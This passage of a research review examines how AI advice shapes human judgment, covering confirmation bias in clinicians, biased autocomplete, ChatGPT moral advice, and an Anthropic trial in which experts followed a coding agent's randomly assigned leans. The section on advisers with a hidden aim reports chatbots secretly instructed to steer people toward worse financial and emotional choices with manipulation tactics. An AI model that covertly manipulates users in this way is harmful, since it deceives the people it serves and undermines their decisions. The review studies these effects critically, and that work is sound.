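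The effect on behaviour may also be small. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. Agreement added about 0.38 points of trust, which would raise the odds by only about 10% if agreement affected behaviour only through trust. The officers never recorded their own choice before seeing the recommendation, so some may not have disagreed with the "unexpected" one. The choices of a group that saw no recommendation could have helped to check this, but Selten and colleagues left that group out of the analysis.

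In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental health professionals and psychology students to assess a patient with the help of a mock AI system for triage (deciding what care someone needs and how urgently). Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their own first diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that didn't. However, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that the study measured acceptance by asking participants to rate how likely they were to accept the recommendation.

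Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the tumour-cell experiment, where they could measure how far the experts moved their estimates. They first examined cases in which the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. For every extra point between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the prediction. They acknowledge that an expert who gave every prediction the same weight (here 0.39) would also produce this result.

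They therefore took cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong, and split them by how close the AI's prediction was to the first estimate:

| | AI within 15 points | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

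This is less clear evidence of confirmation bias than it looks, because the weights for the close cases are fragile. A regression struggles to separate two such similar figures. Rosbach and colleagues also included a close case only if the first estimate, the final estimate and the AI's prediction all erred in the same direction, which left 78 cases. Their 0-to-1 score for movement towards the AI, which doesn't rely on the regression, differed much less (0.55 against 0.49). The confidence gap could partly reflect easier images, on which experts and the AI would tend to agree anyway. The experts had also rated their confidence two weeks earlier, without the AI, so comparing the two ratings would show how much the AI's agreement added.

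People sometimes move towards AI advice that contradicts them. In the 2026 study by Kovach and colleagues, people who were almost certain that the AI was wrong about someone's age moved much further towards its estimate than Bayes' rule would justify. Experts also sometimes switch sides after an AI agent disagrees with them. The preference for agreement is not unique to AI advice either. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports a study in which people rated the credibility of health advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. Across all three, advice that matched common expectations averaged 3.46 out of 5, while accurate but counterintuitive advice averaged 3.12.

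### Stereotypes and risk scores

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) use "selective adherence" for the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Their participants acted as members of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The scores came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so following the score meant setting the evaluations aside.

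Most participants ignored the score, although the researchers had described it as 95% accurate. For about half of them, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. The table shows how many chose to let her go:

| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
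| Public, both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Among the 792 members of the public, the overall gap was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), and most of it came from the consultants' scores. The 1,203 civil servants were instead less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go. They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal at the tax authorities, who had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor and had wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They think it possible, but less likely, that the civil servants merely wanted to appear unprejudiced.

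The experiment also can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. The teacher with the Moroccan surname always had the lowest score, so participants who were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher regardless of her score would produce the same gap. The researchers could have checked this by adding a group in which the Moroccan-Dutch teacher had the highest score.

Green and Chen's experiment on risk scores is more convincing because it covered both favourable and unfavourable predictions. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants agreed with the algorithm more when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one. Green and Chen also collected predictions from people who saw no score, so prejudice unrelated to the score is less likely to explain the result.

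Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges were required to consider risk scores starting in 2011. In a 2018 study of court records, Stevenson found that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. The judges may have seen other differences between the cases that the score missed, which court records can't rule out.

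### When agreement is a good reason for trust

A doctor can have good reason to trust an AI more when it agrees with her. Suppose she is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they are both right in 56 and both wrong in 6, so when they agree, the AI is right in 56 out of 62 cases, or 90%. They disagree in the other 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of these, or 63%.

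This could explain the trust ratings of the police officers and psychologists, and at least some of the pathologists' extra confidence. It could also explain why self-described experts were more sceptical. A doctor who correctly believes she is right 90% of the time should expect the same AI to be right in only 31% of their disagreements.

It doesn't explain why people keep their own answer when they know the AI is more accurate. The first doctor should switch to the AI's answer whenever the two disagree, because the AI is right in 63% of those cases. It also doesn't justify giving a high risk score more weight because the defendant is black. Someone who believes the stereotype will see the score as confirmation, but the stereotype deserves weight only if it adds accurate information that the score lacks.

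Agreement also means less when the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right as often as before, but they are both wrong in 15 cases out of 100 because the same misleading features fool them both:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI agree | 62% of cases | 80% of cases |
| AI right when they agree | 90% | 81% |
| AI right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |

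If the AI and the doctor tend to make the same errors, the AI is hardly more accurate when it agrees with her than it is in general, so its agreement should not make her much more confident. She should also be more willing to accept its answer when they disagree.

### How the weight changes with distance

When two numerical estimates have independent errors of known size, the best weight for each doesn't depend on how far apart they are. A clinician whose typical error is 20 points should give a weight of 0.8 to an AI whose typical error is 10 points, whether the AI's estimate is 45% or 95%.

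That changes if the AI sometimes fails completely. Suppose it displays a random number between 0 and 100 in one case out of ten. If the clinician's own estimate is 40% and the AI displays 45%, the chance that it has failed is only about 6%, and the best weight to give its estimate is about 0.75. If it displays 95%, the chance of failure rises to about 56%, and the best weight falls to about 0.35. A sensible person may therefore discount advice far from her own view, and in the data this would look much like confirmation bias.

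In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), 257 business students in South Korea each rated the credit of 30 companies on a 20-step scale. After each first estimate, the students saw an AI's rating and chose whether to accept the advice and change their answer, which they did in about a third of cases. For each extra step between the two ratings, they were about 6.6 percentage points more likely to revise, but those who revised moved a slightly smaller share of the way toward the AI's rating (about 0.02 less per step).

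When the AI's answer is further from their own, more people revise, but those who do cover a smaller share of the gap. Suppose 20% of people revise when the gap is two steps, and they cover 70% of it. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that at six steps, about 46% would revise and cover about 61%. The average weight of advice, including people who didn't move, would double from 0.14 to 0.28.

In this example, people make the least use of advice that nearly agrees with them. This could still fit with confirmation bias, because a student who is only one step from the AI may see no need to change her answer and simply feel surer of it. The scale itself probably explains part of the fall in the share of the gap that people close, because someone one step away from the AI's rating cannot move only part of the way towards it.

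### Telling confirmation bias from anchoring

If people anchor on an AI's figure, it should influence them whether or not it fits their view, whereas under confirmation bias its influence should depend on the fit. Martínez and Martínez argue that researchers can't tell which is happening unless they know what people thought beforehand. They criticise a 2025 experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues because nobody asked the physicians what they suspected before a patient suggested a diagnosis.

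Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment in which some physicians would get a neutral cue, such as hearing that this is the 47th patient of the day, and others a meaningful one, such as a suggested diagnosis. Half of each group would write down their own hypotheses before the cue and half afterwards. A control group would get no cue. If the neutral cue shifted people's judgments, that would be anchoring. If a meaningful cue had a different effect on physicians who already had a hypothesis, confirmation bias would be a more likely explanation.

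Comparing an AI's suggestion with an irrelevant number would work better for numerical judgments than for diagnoses, since the number 47 can hardly pull a physician towards a particular disease. Researchers could ask clinicians to estimate the risk of sepsis after showing them the number 70, either as the AI's estimate or as the patient's bed number. If only the AI's estimate influenced them, that wouldn't prove confirmation bias, because they may have reasonably treated it as information. Researchers would also need to vary whether the AI's figure was close to the clinician's first estimate, and record whether the clinician looked for evidence against it.

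### Errors that nobody checks

When an AI confirms a mistake, people have little reason to look again. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used an AI to help assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Hardly any physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The AI didn't cause the original mistakes, but a safeguard that responds only to disagreement would have missed them. In the example with overlapping errors, 15 out of 100 diagnoses would be wrong even if a perfect reviewer settled every disagreement.

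Medical ethicists disagree about whether a diagnosis needs a second human opinion when an AI agrees with it. According to *AI and XAI second opinion*, Kempt and Nagel would let the AI provide the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even when the AI agrees. The choice depends largely on how often the physician and the AI make the same mistake. Diagnoses they agree on are wrong about 10% of the time in the example with independent errors and 19% of the time in the one with overlapping errors. A hospital could estimate its own rate by asking a second doctor to assess a random sample of agreed cases without seeing either answer.

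Some systems also make agreement more common without making it more informative. In the credit experiment, about half of the students got advice from an AI that used participants' own first estimates. When students had no previous rating of the company to refer to, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's as they rated more companies. Users may also prefer an AI that shares their mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that made different errors, although the second would be more useful for catching their mistakes.

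## Do language model suggestions change what people write and think?

When people write with a language model that favours one side of an issue, their text leans towards that side, and so do their opinions in surveys afterwards. The text changes more than the opinions do, partly because the model wrote some of it.

Suppose a resident who mildly supports closing her high street to cars is writing to the council. She types "The closure", and a writing assistant suggests "would take customers away from small shops". In text, an anchor can be a phrase like this, the stance it expresses, or a whole draft to edit. She can accept the phrase or reject it. The closest she can come to partial adjustment is to write something milder, such as a sentence admitting that a few shops might suffer.

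Researchers can measure the share of words a writer accepts from the model, but this misses any influence on the words she writes herself, and she may accept a phrase because it matches what she already meant to say. They can ask judges to rate the stance of each sentence, but the ratings don't show whether she believes what she wrote. They can also ask her opinion later, preferably among unrelated questions so that she doesn't guess the purpose.

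When AI supplies a finished draft, researchers can measure how much the writer changes it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. They then had to edit an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and mostly lightly (a median similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical). This could be strong anchoring, but the writers had already given their views, so the paragraphs may have matched those views without editing. A better test would include paragraphs that deliberately overstated the writer's view, to see whether people left those unedited just as often.

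### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, a now outdated language model. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant typed out a suggested continuation letter by letter, and the writer could accept it word by word.

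Five hundred judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assisted group's average differed from the control group's by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

Much of this shift may come from text the model wrote. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, completed 25% together with the model and accepted 11.5% whole. The intended side was taken by 86% of the full sentences the model suggested and 62% of its endings for sentences people had begun. If people accepted a typical mix of these in place of typical sentences of their own, the accepted text alone would shift the average stance by about 0.20 to 0.25. That estimate is probably too high, because people accepted more suggestions when they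 already agreed with the model, and would often have written something similar. The researchers could settle the question by comparing only the sentences people wrote entirely by themselves.

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The shift was 0.38 among those who took less than 160 seconds and still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers concluded that convenience explains part of the effect but not all of it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because accepting suggestions also speeds up writing. Some people may have been quick because they accepted a lot of text, whatever their reason.

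The assistants also shifted the opinions people reported in the survey afterwards. Of the people whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. This is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, less than half the shift in the writing. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (0.19 standard deviations).

Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Only 30% of those who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, and only 10% of those who agreed with it did. About 20% of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed. These answers are hard to interpret, since someone who has changed her mind may sincerely find the arguments for her new opinion balanced.

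The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and did not lean further as people wrote. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence against gradual persuasion by argument. But people might still have been persuaded at the start, since suggestions could be two sentences long and one good point might be enough.

### Biased autocomplete

An experiment with only these groups can't show whether writing with the suggestions has more effect than reading the same arguments would. Several of the same researchers examined this question in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

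In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another had autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list.

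The arguments alone don't seem to account for the whole effect. But the two groups differed in more than whether they wrote with the AI. One group read the list once, at the start, while the other kept seeing suggestions fitted to what they had just typed. A fairer comparison would show people the same suggestions at the same moments, with no way to insert them.

Roughly 30% of the people given autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. People who refuse every suggestion are probably more opposed to the AI's position than average, so comparing them with the whole control group should, if anything, understate the effect on them.

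The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote. The 2023 study had not done this because it might have made people feel committed to their answers. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

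The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others right afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

Warnings have worked better in a task with right and wrong answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) used tissue samples like those in Vicente and Matute's experiments and found that a warning about errors reduced the bias that people picked up from the AI. People who hear that the labels may be wrong can look at the cells again, but there is no similar check for people who hear that an assistant is biased against the death penalty. Its point about the Eighth Amendment may be good despite the bias, so the failed warnings don't prove that people were behaving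 irrationally.

Suggested wording can also affect decisions it doesn't mention. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which people used AI suggestions to write an evaluation of a worker called either John or Jennifer. They offered Jennifer a lower salary than John when the suggestions were neutral or emphasised warmth, but the gap largely disappeared when the suggestions described her as analytical and confident. The researchers attribute this to the words evaluators used rather than to persuasion. However, calling someone analytical is also a claim about her, and evaluators may have believed it.

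### Advice with and without reasons

If a chatbot persuades people through its reasons, they should follow its advice less when it gives none. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, using a dilemma in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would kill him but stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

Each of the 1,269 participants read advice either to push the stranger or not to. It came from an early version of ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that its source was "a moral advisor". They also removed the argument from half of the answers and left the verdict unchanged. The table shows how many people then said that pushing was right:

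| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

Among people who saw only ChatGPT's verdict, at least 54 in 100 would have answered differently if it had given the opposite advice. Adding an argument did not measurably increase the advice's influence. When ChatGPT advised pushing, a rough 95% interval for the argument's added effect, estimated from the group sizes, runs from −16 to 2 percentage points, so a large increase is unlikely.

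Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and justify it to themselves afterwards. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source lower on moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 out of 6, when the advice came with an argument). But they found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think that people raised their opinion of the advice to make up for its source. People might also have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and judged its answer by that standard.

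The results show that people didn't need the stated argument, but they may not have relied on the verdict alone. The main arguments in this dilemma are easy to think of: five lives count for more than one, and it is wrong to use a person as a tool. Someone who reads "push him" may think of the first argument herself, and someone who reads "don't" may think of the second. A harder problem, where people couldn't guess the reasoning, would better test whether reasons matter. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show which verdict moved people more.

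In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They then showed participants the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker and let them change their ratings. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw either a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT or a poor one that was vague, supported the opposite conclusion, or was about cats when the statement was about humans.

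More than half of participants moved towards the verdict even when it came with no explanation. The type of explanation made some difference, but often less than getting a verdict at all. The share who moved includes any movement, so someone who already agreed and went from 6 to 7 counts the same as someone who went from −6 to 7. Participants also believed they were testing a tool for catching misinformation, which gave them a reason to trust a verdict that came without an explanation.

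People sometimes respond to the quality of AI advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), the share of dilemmas in which people preferred the AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% once they could see how good it was, and to 53.7% when they didn't know it came from an AI. Quality seems to affect whose advice people choose, but the reasons given for a verdict may matter much less once people have seen it.

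### Advisers with a hidden aim

In all of these experiments the AI made its suggestion and stopped, but a chatbot can also keep talking. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues studied this in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (PNAS, September 2026). Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical choices, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three worse ones, such as a tracker with a low upfront price and a costly subscription.

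*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that participants rated all four options, talked to an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. A second had secret instructions to promote one of the worse options, with 100 points for steering the person to it, 50 for another bad option and 0 for the best one. A third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

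Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that preferences shifted towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial choices and 20 in the emotional ones. The odds ratios below compare the odds of rating the promoted option above the best one with the odds in the neutral group:

| | Financial: odds ratio | Financial: called it helpful | Emotional: odds ratio | Emotional: called it helpful |
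|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 97.5% | 1 | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 5.24 | 86.8% | 5.52 | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 7.96 | 78.9% | 5.71 | 75.6% |

If 30% of people would have preferred the bad option after talking to the neutral adviser, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 69%, which is 2.3 times as many people, not five. The six groups had only about 39 people each, so small differences in the helpfulness ratings mean little. Some participants suspected an ulterior motive without being prompted.

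The list of tactics made no clear difference, but that does not establish Nonalgorithmic's conclusion that a hidden aim was enough by itself. The second adviser also had each participant's personality profile and was instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. The experiment therefore compares two manipulative advisers, one of which had a longer list of methods. Testing the aim alone would require an adviser that just names the worse option.

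A financial experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested both good and bad advice. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), 64% of participants chose the better savings provider without advice, 87% did when an AI recommended it, and 34% did when the AI recommended the worse one. The good advice corrected about 64% of the mistakes people would have made alone, while the bad advice turned about 47% of the correct choices into mistakes. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence.

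### Which of these effects are anchoring?

The resident's letter could turn out less favourable to the closure for several reasons:

- She accepts the phrase about shops because it saves her typing. Her letter changes, but her opinion need not.
- She hadn't considered the shops and finds the point convincing, so the assistant has persuaded her.
- She rereads her letter and concludes that she must have doubts. Psychologists call this self-perception: people infer their attitudes partly from what they do.
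- She rejects the phrase, but it has made her think of other drawbacks. This is selective accessibility, the account of anchoring that applies most naturally to text.

Accepting suggestions saves effort, which probably explains a good part of the change in people's writing, since the accepted text could produce much of that change. Saved effort can't explain the change in their survey answers, because the survey had no suggested text to accept.

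Self-perception could explain the survey answers of people who accepted many suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues favour a similar explanation, noting that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted suggestions often. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, and in the later study even those who accepted none changed their opinions. Self-perception could explain their change only if the suggestions had made the sentences they wrote themselves more one-sided.

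The shift among people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions is the best candidate for anchoring. One mechanism that Williams-Ceci mentions, biased scanning, is close to selective accessibility, in which the AI's side of the issue comes to mind more easily. Ordinary persuasion would explain the shift just as well, since people can reject the AI's wording and still accept its point. Researchers could test between these explanations by first asking people to list every consideration they know of. Persuasion should work mainly through arguments missing from the list, while selective accessibility could also work through arguments already on it.

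The response to moral advice looks more like attribute substitution, in which people answer "what does the adviser say?" instead of "what is right?", although people who supplied their own arguments would have given the same answers. The advisers with a hidden aim had ten turns to argue, flatter and mislead, so "persuasion" or "deception" describes their influence better than "anchoring".

None of these experiments used a suggestion that participants knew was worthless, like the number on the wheel. Researchers could have participants toss a coin to decide which side the assistant takes, and limit the assistant to phrases that express a stance without a reason, such as "is a bad idea". If participants' opinions still shifted toward the side the coin chose, persuasion would be an unlikely cause. Participants who accepted a phrase might still have inferred their opinion from what they wrote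 (self-perception), so the result would be most informative for those who rejected every phrase.

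## Do experts keep their own judgment when several answers are defensible?

In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, professional analysts chose between two sound ways of handling their data. They picked the one their AI agent favoured 86% of the time, though a coin toss had decided which one the agent favoured. An agent is an AI system that carries out work in many steps, such as writing and running code. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran the trial and describe it in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

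### Four choices and a recommendation

The 50 analysts were experienced in causal inference, which means working out what a programme causes rather than what merely accompanies it. They spent about an hour using the coding agent Claude Code to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it, and set the threshold at a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but did not define productivity.

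Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options the analysts faced. The agreement rates come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026):

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
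| Method | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in productivity at farms that joined to the change at farms that didn't. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for other differences between them.

For each decision, a random draw gave the agent a side, or "lean". The agent had hidden instructions to treat that side as its own view, raise it unprompted and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide inconvenient results, but it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. A fifth draw gave it a lean on the final recommendation.

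An agent with no influence would have matched about half of the analysts' choices. Across the four analytical decisions, the agent's lean changed the chance that an analyst chose a given option by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is another way to express the 86% match rate. If the lean determines 72 decisions in 100 and analysts make the other 28 without regard to it, they will match the agent on about 14 of those by chance, for a total of about 86.

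### Analysts who already had a view

In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its answer. Analysts switched sides in about 12 of the 20 cases where the agent disagreed with them (60%) and about 1 of the 18 where it agreed (6%). With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is too wide to be chance. The researchers estimated the gap at 53 percentage points.

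Some experts would have changed their minds without any prompting. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) questions the common assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas stay fixed. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often that happened here, but it may be too low because hearing the agent agree could have made people less likely to reconsider.

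One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst agreed to use its recommendation.

The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers when the AI contradicted them. Unlike the analysts, they had no agent to make the change for them, and their question had a right answer, which gave them more reason to keep their original answers.

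### From the choices to the recommendation

The effect of the agent's lean on the recommendation itself was less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The registered estimate was 17 points (p = 0.069), which is compatible with anything from no effect to one about twice as large. The lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this could also be chance (p = 0.11).

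By that stage there was less left to decide, because each earlier choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. If an analyst finds a gain of 5% among the farms that joined and 2% across the full membership, her choice of which group to cover has more or less settled what she will recommend.

In an exploratory analysis, analysts' leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of their recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The 82% comes from at most 50 recommendations and 16 possible combinations of leans, so a new group of analysts might well be less predictable. Still, an agent could plausibly have a large influence on a recommendation by swaying those decisions, without ever arguing for the recommendation itself.

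Analysts also reach different estimates from the same data outside this trial. Serafin Grundl had AI agents and human economists do the same causal-inference tasks. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes the finding that the two groups had similar median estimates, but that estimates varied considerably within each group, with more extreme values among the humans. Some of that variation may come from mistakes rather than defensible choices.

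### What a random lean can and can't show

Studies of wrong AI advice have to account for mistakes people would have made without it, and the cases the AI gets wrong may be unusual. Randomly assigning which defensible answer the AI favors avoids both problems, because neither the data nor the analysts' training can explain why the two groups chose differently.

With two defensible options, following the lean wasn't necessarily a mistake. The result also doesn't reveal why the analysts followed the agent, and at least three explanations fit:

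- Anchoring. The agent gave its side before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Hearing the case for one option could have brought mainly supporting evidence to mind, as selective accessibility predicts.
- Persuasion. The agent made an honest case and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Someone who hears one good argument and no counterargument can reasonably be convinced.
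- Indifference. An analyst who thinks both options are fine loses nothing by letting the agent pick. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Indifference probably explains a good share of the 86%, but it explains the 12 or so switches less well, because those analysts had expressed a preference. Indifference is also a poor justification when the choice can decide the recommendation. Four decisions with two options each give only 16 analyses, so an analyst with a coding agent could have run them all and told the board how much the answer varied.

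KIberblick calls the effect anchoring, but its evidence doesn't establish that. The choices left no room for partial adjustment, and the agent always gave reasons, so its arguments may have persuaded the analysts. A follow-up could compare an agent that argues for an option with one that only names it and one that uses it in the code without mentioning it. If analysts accepted all three about equally often, the arguments would matter little. A separate group working without an agent could say how much they cared about each choice, to help measure indifference.

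### Did the analysts know?

After the task, the analysts explained in writing, for each decision, why they had chosen one option over the other. They couldn't see their conversation with the agent while they wrote. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

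The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems. When asked why they used yield per hectare, people will normally give a reason rather than say who suggested it. Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments may have found them convincing, or may have gone along with the agent and used the arguments as a handy justification when they had to give one in the survey. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

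Just over half of the analysts (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been partly right, since the agent's direct influence on the recommendation was uncertain, but they seem to have missed how much the earlier choices had already determined. Confidence differed little between analysts who had followed every lean and those who had resisted at least one. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it), the two groups averaged 71 and 73, respectively.

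Experts also overlook influences that don't come from AI. According to The Transmitter, estate agents largely denied that a manipulated asking price had affected their valuations, while students admitted it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly captures its influence. Organisations that require staff to disclose AI use should expect the same problem, because the statement "the agent wrote the code" can be true and still omit what mattered most here, the agent's influence on people's judgment.

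### Faster work with fewer serious flaws

The agent also reduced serious flaws and saved time. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which reports were written with the agent found serious flaws of method or code in 6 of these 11 analysts' reports and in 3 of the 50 written with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

The difference in flaws is too large to be luck, but the agent may not account for all of it. According to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI, and people who make that choice may differ in skill or in how they work. A manager would still have good reason to want analysts to use the agent, but its skill at avoiding coding errors isn't evidence about which measure of productivity a board has in mind.

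The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Someone who had worked for a cooperative might have had a firm view on whether costs belong in the measure. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. No reasonable change of analysis would remove the 72-point effect, but the late registration is a reason for extra caution about the 17-point effect on recommendations.

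The agent was also told to take a side, which an ordinary agent isn't. But when the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts follow those preferences as readily as the randomly assigned ones, several teams using the same model could agree without checking anything independently. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning about such false consensus.

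### Does more expertise help?

In the trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is weak evidence that these traits don't matter, because the trial had 50 participants and nearly all of them followed the agent, which left little variation to explain. The sample also had no real beginners. Almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, but everyone had passed a test on causal inference.

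Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, compared a wider range of people on a task where the agent's usual answer was wrong. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists think aloud while using an agent for 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. A large American software company had used the task in hiring.

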